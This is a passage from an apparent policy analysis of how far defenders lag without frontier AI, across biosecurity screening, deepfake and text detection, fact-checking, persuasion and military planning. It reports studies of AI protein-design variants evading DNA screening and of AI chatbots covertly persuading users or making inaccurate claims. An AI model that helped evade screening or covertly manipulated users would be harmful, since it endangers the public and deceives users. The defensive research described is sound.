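The best model's error was 22 per cent lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. But the error of GPT-5, from August 2025, was within 3 per cent of that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the state of the art when the paper appeared. GPT-5 also beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026. A defender using a model one year behind would therefore lose little here, but none of the five models tested dates from 2024. The differences may be smaller in practice, because the models were scored on the same data that the search used to choose its programs.

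Health agencies do not need their own frontier model to benefit. The search produces an ordinary program, which an agency can run on its own computers without the model that wrote it. A team with the best model could write the software and share it, although someone would have to update it as the disease changed.

Small forecasting models may also be enough. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes a general model for predicting any series of numbers. The model forecast respiratory infections in Europe from past case rates alone, and was competitive with the European hub's ensemble in the short term and better at longer range. The paper recommends such models for places with few specialist forecasters.

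Some of the uncertainty comes from the diseases themselves. In its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the CDC found that the combined peak in admissions fell within its expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as its experts had predicted.

### Sequencing wastewater

Sewage contains genetic material from everyone whose toilets drain into it, including people who never see a doctor. A laboratory can test it for a known virus or use *metagenomic sequencing* to read all the genetic material in it. Metagenomic sequencing can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for, which is why the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, works on it.

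Whether it finds an outbreak depends first on how many people the sample covers. If a share *i* of the population is infected and *N* people contribute, the chance that at least one of them is infected is

1 − (1 − *i*)^*N*

A model can find a virus only if the sample contains it. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a sample from 100 people has a 10 per cent chance of including an infected person. The chance is 63 per cent with 1,000 people and almost 100 per cent with 10,000.

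Detection also depends on how much genetic material the laboratory reads, because nearly all of it comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. Suppose the laboratory reads *R* fragments, that a share *a* of them would come from the virus if everyone were infected, and that the analysis needs *k* fragments of the virus to recognise an outbreak. It will then detect the outbreak once the infected share reaches

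*i* = *k* / (*R* × *a*)

With invented values of one billion for *R*, one in 100,000 for *a* and 100 for *k*, a laboratory detects an outbreak when 1 per cent of people are infected. The value of *a* varies widely between viruses. Gut viruses tend to reach sewage in larger amounts than lung viruses, so the same laboratory may detect some outbreaks later than others.

A better model can reduce *k* by recognising the virus from fewer fragments. If infections double every four days, halving *k* brings detection forward by four days. Reading ten times as many fragments brings it forward by 13 days, because a tenfold increase is a little more than three doublings. A laboratory that takes a week to return results loses more time than the better model saves. Wastewater monitoring is therefore limited mainly by its data, which depend on the number of sites, the depth of sequencing and the speed of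 the laboratory.

The models that help are specialised. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that resembles a language model but was trained on DNA and RNA from wastewater, more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (the letters of genetic code) in total. Because it learned what sewage ordinarily contains, such a model might detect fragments that don't belong there. The paper describes it as an initial step, and how much it reduces *k* in a working system has not yet been measured. A city with an older model of this kind would probably gain more from adding sampling sites than from replacing the model.

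### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order matches a known pathogen or toxin. Someone trying to evade this check could use AI protein-design tools to produce variants of a dangerous protein whose genetic sequences differ from those in the companies' databases.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well screening software detected such variants. The researchers worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by one of them. At first, the companies' software could not reliably detect the variants, and thousands passed unnoticed. After an update, it caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous ones, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The variants existed only as computer predictions,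 so it is unclear how many would have worked as real proteins.

The design software in this test was open-source, so a buyer would not have needed a frontier model. The age of the screening software matters more than the age of any general-purpose model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a newly updated tool catches 97 per cent of dangerous variants and that progress in protein design lowers this by two percentage points a month. A company that updates once a year would catch 85 per cent on average, and one that updates every three months would catch 94 per cent.

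IDT, a DNA manufacturer, recommends continuously testing screening tools against new variants, as the study advises. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expects it will be harder to predict dangerous proteins that don't yet exist and so aren't in any database. Better biological models are likely to help most with this problem, because the software would have to predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles.

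Even perfect screening software protects only against orders placed with companies that use it. Governments can get more companies to screen well by rewarding or requiring it, which the study also recommends. Companies need to limit false positives too. Nearly all their customers have legitimate reasons to order DNA, so even a low error rate would create a lot of work for the people who check flagged orders, as happens with security alerts.

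### How much AI helps novices in the laboratory

The danger from an order that slips through depends on whether the buyer can use the DNA. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI gives novices the practical skills to do so. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for up to eight weeks on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

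Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, but this difference could have been due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

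The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does. People who used the models found them less helpful as the weeks went on.

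AI helps novices far more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. But on one virology test with long written answers, novices with and without access scored about the same. Comparing the two studies suggests that, in mid-2025, practical skill was a larger obstacle than knowledge.

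We can learn little from these results about the models of December 2026. The trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. They expect novices to get better at using models, and biology-specific tools have improved since. Anyone can now download open-weight models that score higher on general tests than those in the trial, and run them without a developer's safety filters. If these models let many more novices finish the work, which a new trial could test, the 3 per cent of variants that updated screening misses would become more dangerous, even if the screening had not got worse.

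## Detecting disinformation

Software that detects fake media misses more as the tools for making it improve, just as software that screens DNA orders misses more as protein-design tools improve. Fake media is only part of disinformation, since people also write lies themselves and chatbot text can be true. Defenders have four tasks: recognising machine-written text, recognising fake images, audio and video, checking whether a claim is true, and finding accounts that secretly work together. The disadvantage of using an older model differs by task.

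### Recognising machine-written text

Developers usually build a detector for AI-written text by training a small language model on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI model. The detector learns differences in wording, gives each new text a score, and flags texts that score above a threshold the user sets. A lower threshold catches more AI-written text but also flags more human-written text.

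*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on imitations of them by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and two other models. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2 per cent of the imitations. A free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, flagged 31 to 78 per cent of the human passages, depending on the genre, and missed up to 51 per cent of the imitations. These figures overstate the accuracy of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same passages. They do not expect the results to last, and recommend regular public audits similar to bank stress tests.

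A year later, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how detectors go out of date. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained small, 125-million-parameter detectors and set their thresholds so that they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-written abstracts. The detectors differed only in which versions' rewrites they were trained on.

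| Detector trained on | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The version it judges | 99.9% (median) |
| Only earlier versions from the same developer, in 18 of 20 cases | 85.5% or more |
| Only earlier versions, judging GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Only earlier versions, judging Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta | 3.8% |

A detector can work for several releases in a row and fail at the next. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their nearest predecessors'. Across all pairs of versions, the more their word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did at catching text from the other (rank correlation −0.85). Defenders can compare word frequencies as soon as a new model comes out for an early sign of whether to retrain a detector.

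The number of months since training is a worse guide. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 per cent of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 caught 86 per cent of those by Qwen3.8.

New examples can't simply replace old ones either, because people still use older models. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest versions caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions at once. Running 23 detectors side by side caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9 per cent of human abstracts. (If each detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent and their mistakes were independent, the share would be 1 − 0.99^23, or 21 per cent.) A single detector trained on all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8 per cent, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its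 training data included examples from that model.

Pangram made a similar trade-off in the same study, wrongly flagging one human abstract in 5,000 but missing 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram has since retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, so its current product may do better. Test results also depend heavily on the kind of text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero caught every sample from recent frontier models and flagged none of 200 human texts. The two often disagree on real newspaper articles, whose true authorship is unknown. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written.

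Disinformation often spreads in short posts, which give detectors little text to analyze. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates Telegram discussions during a crisis, notes that text detectors have limited reliability on short social-media posts in several languages. Most posts are also harmless, so false positives accumulate, as they do with security alerts.

### Recognising fake images, audio and video

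Detectors of fake media also learn from labelled examples. Some video detectors score each frame separately and average the results, while others use changes between frames. The usual measure, *AUC*, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested free detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, some real and some fake, that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The material came from 88 websites in 52 languages. The detectors' average AUC was 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on the older test sets their developers had used. The study then trained the same detectors on 60 per cent of the new material and tested them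 on the rest. The table shows the best detector for each medium after this training.

| Detector | AUC on older tests | AUC on the 2024 material | AUC after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The detectors' designs stayed the same, so the gains came from the new examples. These gains probably overstate how well the retrained detectors would do on fakes from 2025, because the training and test items came from the same year and sources.

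The best commercial deepfake detectors correctly classified about 78 per cent of videos, 89 per cent of audio and 82 per cent of images. The audio figure is inflated because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label the audio. They estimate that trained human analysts would be right at least 90 per cent of the time, and suspect that commercial detectors outperform free ones mainly because of better training data. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) raised a simple free image detector's accuracy from 63 to 81 per cent by tuning its training more carefully, nearly matching the best commercial image detector.

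Fakes have since improved. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The test paired 271 real clips of one person speaking with 2,420 clips from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The best detector scored 0.70. Another, which had scored 0.94 on a different recent test of face fakes, scored 0.50.

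They then retrained that best detector from scratch on the clips of official statements, using 71 real videos and 71 fakes from one generator. They repeated this with three open-weight generators and tested each version on the other clips.

| Fakes to detect | AUC with 2019 training data | Retrained on HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Retrained on Wan 2.2 | Retrained on LTX 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
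| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Average over all seven generators | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

A few dozen fakes from a free generator made the detector far better at detecting fakes from three closed generators released later. But fakes from LTX 2.3, the newest of the seven generators, made it worse on average. A defender therefore needs examples from several generators and has to test which ones help.

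In the same study, volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, did about as well as the best of the nine detectors had done before retraining. They recognised 52.6 per cent of the new fakes and 76 per cent of the real videos, all muted and five seconds long. They recognised only 25 per cent of one set of fakes from LTX 2.3, and mistook about the same share of real videos for fakes. Three detectors scored 0.80 to 0.84 on that set, so software can find traces that people miss.

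### A frontier model or fresh examples

The opponent sets the difficulty of detecting machine-made content, but the evidence doesn't show that defenders need a frontier model. A detector with 125 million parameters caught nearly all the text from a given version of a generator after training on that version alone. Defenders mostly lacked examples to train on. However, neither Nakajima and Mizuno nor Shykula and colleagues tested a frontier general-purpose model as a detector, so one might still do better on generators that no detector has trained on.

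A defender's effective lag is therefore the time since its detector was last retrained on text from the newest generators. Suppose a release as disruptive as Muse-Glimmer comes out every six months, everyone who spreads disinformation switches to it at once, and a detector catches 4 per cent of its text before retraining and 97 per cent afterwards. A defender who retrains after one month catches about 82 per cent over the six months, and one who takes three months catches about half. Few real attackers switch that fast, so defenders would miss less than these figures imply.

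Fresh training examples are easy to produce when anyone can use the generator. Nakajima and Mizuno trained each of their detectors on 3,164 rewritten abstracts of about 250 words, or fewer than 800,000 words in total. But developers' terms can restrict which examples defenders may use. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Claude because of Anthropic's requirements, and the platform through which Shykula and colleagues bought commercial videos does not let customers train models on them. Unreleased models produce no public examples. A lack of access to frontier models can therefore hurt defenders even when they don't need one to do the detecting.

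Even a well-maintained detector makes mistakes. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues guess that proprietary detectors are right about 95 per cent of the time on images and videos from known generators, if nobody has altered the file to fool them. They warn that a better detector's remaining failures can do more damage, because people trust its verdicts more. Tests on 21 generators from 2016 to 2024 in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) suggest that a detector's confidence scores become unreliable on the generators it handles badly, whatever their release date. A defender should therefore measure accuracy on each new generator before relying on those scores.

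### Checking whether a claim is true

Automated fact-checking needs evidence as well as a model. In the AVeriTeC competition, software receives a real claim, such as one a professional fact-checking site has examined, and searches a collection of web pages for evidence. It then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. A correct verdict counts only if the evidence behind it is good enough.

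According to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), most of the 21 teams relied on very large models, mainly closed ones such as GPT-4o, and the winner scored 63 per cent. For 2025 the organisers wanted systems that smaller fact-checking organisations could afford, so they allowed only open-weight models, one graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, and an average of 60 seconds per claim.

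*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the winning system. It finds ten relevant passages, adds the text around each, and gives up to 60,000 characters to Qwen3 14B, an open-weight model from April 2025. The model writes questions and answers, then chooses a verdict. The system scored 0.33, compared with 0.27 for the runner-up and 0.20 for the organisers' example system. The organisers had changed the scoring method since 2024, so these scores are not directly comparable with that year's 63 per cent.

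Ullrich and Drchal also compared models within the same system, using practice claims. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.40, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.39, and Qwen3 14B scored 0.41 or 0.42, depending on whether it reasoned at length first. Within a year, a model that fits on one GPU had thus caught up with a leading closed model. They credit much of their success to giving the model long passages, whereas the organisers' system gave it single sentences.

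A defender with an older model therefore does nearly as well as one with the best systems of 2024, but the comparison includes no frontier model from 2025 or 2026. A system that gets a third of claims right could be improved a lot. The gains may be largest on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, where the top 2024 systems did much worse than on clearly true or false claims.

The competition also left out much of what makes fact-checking hard. The organisers supplied the web pages, and Ullrich and Drchal list live search as future work. During a crisis, nobody may yet have published the evidence needed to settle a claim, so even a better model could not find it. Ullrich and Drchal also optimised the winning system only for English. A model that does well in one language may do poorly in another. Llama models, for example, did far worse than Qwen3 on clinical notes in Wuhan. A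 newsroom working in Hausa or Ukrainian would have to test a small model on the claims it checks before trusting it.

### Finding accounts that work together

A campaign that runs hundreds of fake accounts leaves traces in their behavior, even if every post looks normal. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains the usual method, which assumes that genuine users differ from one another. Analysts link each account to its actions, such as the web addresses it shared or the hashtags it used. They then connect accounts that took the same action, more strongly the more actions they share, and look for tightly connected groups.

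A calculation shows why shared actions are good evidence. If *n* links are circulating, and two unconnected accounts share *a* and *b* of them at random, they will have on average

*a* × *b* / *n*

links in common. With 10,000 links and 20 shared by each account, that is 0.04 links. Two accounts with ten in common are almost certainly connected in some way, whatever language they write in. Real users do not choose at random, because many people share the same popular story, so overlap in obscure links is stronger evidence than overlap in famous ones.

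Detecting coordinated activity is mostly counting, and an old computer can do it. A network of accounts also shows who acts with whom and when, which a single post can't. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) notes that links such as friendship or following may not be enough to find covert groups. It describes one approach that builds a separate network for each kind of behaviour, such as shared hashtags and shared mentions, and adds the networks together.

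According to *TeleTwin*, most methods look for identical links, copied text or close timing, and language models make these surface signals less dependable. *TeleTwin* also cites an experiment in which bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated network of bots run by a language model. Behavioural detectors therefore also become outdated, and need examples of recent campaigns. These are harder to get than text samples because developers can't supply real campaigns on request, which is one reason for building simulations such as *TeleTwin*.

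Language models can help detect disinformation by comparing the meaning of texts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system for finding fake reviews that adds a language model's numerical summary of each text to the network of reviews. This lets it spot accounts that post at the same time and in similar machine-written language. A newer model might be useful for this, but how much a frontier model would add over a small one is untested.

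Someone still has to judge whether a tight group of accounts is manipulative. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that some coordination is not. Fans of a band and volunteers for a charity also post the same links on the same evening. The platform can judge this best because it holds private records such as logins. Anthropic was similarly able to see a spying campaign that each victim saw only in part. An outside researcher who has a frontier model but only public posts may find less than a platform with simple software.

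### What better models add to persuasion

How fast defenders need to improve depends partly on how fast AI persuasion improves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a study in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a given position. The table shows how many points each factor added on a 100-point scale of agreement.

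| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more replies, with open-weight models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, with closed models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
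| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

Later training and a good instruction mattered more than size. With the second model choosing its replies, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That conclusion needs qualifying because the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations. But open-weight models have long since passed GPT-4o, so restricting frontier models would probably not stop a determined campaign from using persuasive AI.

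Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It therefore made about ten inaccurate claims in a chat of several minutes. The winning AVeriTeC system took 54 seconds per claim, so checking 25 claims would take over 22 minutes. To keep up, fact-checking software would need to be faster and more accurate, and it would need access to the conversation, which is usually private.

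These experiments paid people to have the conversation, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved another group's opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points in a vote on the policy.

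In the covert group, 40 per cent of users never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, their opinions moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.6), a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Brief mentions were therefore rare and had little effect. The experiment covered one policy and a chatbot that its owner controlled, so it doesn't measure what fake accounts could do on social media. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, though again the conversation was certain to happen.

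Persuaders thus seem to be limited mainly by how much attention they can get. If so, finding and removing the accounts that spread a campaign may help more than recognising its text, and it depends less on how new the defender's model is.

### Marks that show where media came from

Defenders can also mark media when someone makes it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Microsoft. A camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made or edited a file. Anyone can check the signature, and tampering with the record invalidates the signature.

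An invisible *watermark* is a set of tiny changes that the generator makes to the image, sound or text itself, which a matching decoder can find later. Google uses one called SynthID to mark the output of its own models. Watermarks are less reliable in text, especially in short passages, according to Young and colleagues.

Checking a file's signature takes only ordinary software, and better video generators don't make it harder. A defender with no AI model gets the same answer as one with the best model, but the check works only on files that carry a signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a C2PA record is evidence of origin when present, but that a missing record is not evidence either way, because use is voluntary and most uploads remove the records. A watermark can survive when the record is removed, so Young and colleagues recommend using both, with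 the watermark holding a number that links to the signed record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a mismatch between the two gives a reviewer a reason to investigate.

A valid mark doesn't prove the content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that C2PA's promoters have sometimes overstated what it can do. The standard guarantees only that software can detect changes to the record and to certain parts of the file. A signed photograph may still show a staged scene. Young and colleagues note that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer, and that conventional cameras working offline cannot produce high-confidence records without secure hardware.

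The largest gap in marking is among people who mean to deceive. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that tracing by marks fails when people run open-source generators on their own machines. Young and colleagues therefore see detectors as the main defence against such content, so fresh examples are again needed. Marks work better for proving that something is genuine. A newspaper or a ministry can sign its videos when it publishes them, and if someone later calls the original a fake, the signature is stronger evidence than any detector's score. Viewers benefit only if the platform keeps the signature and displays it.

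## Supporting military commanders

Military staffs also have to judge which reports to trust, but much of their work is turning information they already have into decisions. They combine information from satellites, drones and people, pick out possible targets and draft *courses of action*, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. They write the briefs and orders that go with these plans, and in a crisis they advise on whether to threaten force, use it or hold back. Only some of this work depends on language models.

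| Task | Main kind of AI | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data and reports | Shared databases and recognition software, more recently with language models | Army exercises, the Iran war |
| Proposing targets | Recognition software that searches surveillance data | Army exercises, the Iran war |
| Drafting courses of action | Planning software, sometimes built on a language model | Air Force experiments |
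| Staff paperwork | Language models | Written tests |
| Advice in a crisis | Language models | Simulations and multiple-choice tests |

### Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

The Pentagon's best-known targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used it in exercises since 2020. According to the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the software takes in surveillance data from a wide area, uses machine learning to identify potential targets, and passes them digitally to whoever will fire (MeriTalk, 2024).

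This is recognition software, which does not write or reason in words. The exercises began two years before ChatGPT came out, so the early progress could not have come from language models.

Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) is a study of the corps for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024) reports that the corps could match the artillery targeting efficiency of the best American unit in recent history with 2,000 fewer people. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* lists the steps that staff otherwise carry out by hand: collecting the data, processing it, seeking permission and matching a weapon to the target. Much of the gain probably came from joining these steps, which doesn't require a frontier model.

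The comparison measures efficiency, not whether the targets were correct. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Cogbill gave the system a "C". The corps's ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which would leave almost no time for a person to check each one.

Maven has since spread through the US armed forces. By early April 2026 the Pentagon had decided to make it a programme of record, which would give it a lasting place in the budget (CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026)). The Next Web reported that by then Maven also ran Anthropic's Claude.

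### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). DASH 2 took place over two weeks in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*). Planners and software had to work out how to strike a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. The table's DASH 2 results come from Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, and its results for the next experiment come from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

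| | Human planners | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, time taken | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, time taken | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| DASH 3, plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best system |

In DASH 2 the software took 0.8 seconds per plan, 400 times faster than the staff's 320 seconds. A few days after the Pentagon announced that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance, Major General Robert Claude said that its plans were not necessarily fully viable. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the more enthusiastic announcement. Both statements could be true, because human planners also make many unworkable plans, as the 48 per cent in DASH 3 suggests.

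The 97 per cent figure describes the best system, while the human figure describes typical performance, so the comparison needs care. The reported speeds also don't quite agree. The Air Force put the software's speed advantage in DASH 3 at up to 90 per cent, which would cut 19 minutes to about two, not to under one. The Air Force team saw no invented facts in DASH 3, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that planning software had made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

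Officers have to spend time checking plans for subtle errors. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than the staff in DASH 2 needed to write three. Even if each plan has a 97 per cent chance of being sound, about a quarter of batches of ten will contain at least one bad plan. Faster planning therefore helps most when the software can also check its plans against fixed limits, such as fuel and range.

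A newer general-purpose model may not be the best way to improve military planning software. In DASH 2, where vendors had built their tools in only two weeks, adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Some planning tools do use language models. *WARBENCH* (2026) describes COA-GPT as using GPT-4 Turbo, a model now about three years old, to generate courses of action quickly. Defenders using models a year behind the frontier can therefore already produce plans fast, and the quality of those plans may depend more on the surrounding software than on the model.

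### Knowing the manual

Much staff work involves questions with an answer in a manual, such as how to treat a wound or maintain a vehicle. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small model could answer them as well as GPT-5, then one of the best models in the world. They further trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that can run on a powerful laptop, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites. They then compared it with GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows which model did better, counting only statistically significant differences.

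| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and related work | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner | EdgeRunner |

EdgeRunner, the small model, tied with or beat GPT-5 in 10 of 12 comparisons. But some of the ties reflect small tests more than equal ability. On cyber operations at medium effort, it made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, and the test's 142 questions were too few to rule out chance. On combat medicine at high effort, it made 69 per cent more errors, which matters more for treating the wounded than its tie on infantry doctrine.

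FitzGerald and colleagues work for the company that sells EdgeRunner. They keep the questions secret for national security reasons, although US officials can ask to audit them. Another language model graded the answers. Three Army officers checked three of the four question sets, and a former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth.

The result is plausible because the task is narrow. FitzGerald and colleagues say they aimed to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning, and their model got worse when they added examples of step-by-step reasoning to its training data. Similarly, *SALUTE* (2026) reports that defence training improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on all eight of its tasks about doctrine and military news. Answering questions about a manual is a fixed-standard task, because the questions do not get harder when an enemy buys a better model. An army can therefore do it on a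 closed network with a specialised older model.

### Working out what the manual leaves open

Mission analysis is harder. Before anyone proposes a plan, the staff reads all the orders and intelligence and states the problem: what the force must do, what it may not do, what it knows, what it is assuming and what the commander still needs to find out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on writing such an analysis for ten invented crises. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements a good analysis should meet or mistakes it should avoid, and a model graded each analysis against them.

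The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the 20 models, the share of requirements met fell as they demanded more judgement:

- 58 per cent when one document stated the answer
- 49 per cent when the model had to combine several documents
- 33 per cent when the model had to infer the answer

Most failures were omissions. In a crisis over Cuba, for example, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and called for publishing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Nothing in the text was wrong, so a busy reader might miss the gap. The models also made three to five of the listed mistakes in each analysis, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

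Newer and larger models did somewhat better. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4, a spring 2026 model, on a scale where a perfect analysis scores 1. Part of that lead came from writing more concisely. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the 3,000-word limit, GPT-5.4 improved more than GPT-6 Astra did, and the difference shrank to about 0.07. Increasing reasoning effort made little consistent difference for any of the five models they tested this way.

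An army using a good open-weight model would lose little on this test. GLM-5.3 scored 0.505 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, a difference too small to show that either is better. All 20 models were newer than Claude Opus 4.5, so the results don't show what a defender one or two years behind would miss. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human analyses for comparison, so 62 per cent might be far below what a competent staff would score or close to it.

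### Advice in a crisis

Judging advice about war is even harder, because experts disagree about the right answer. Researchers therefore mostly measure how often models recommend force and how consistent their advice is.

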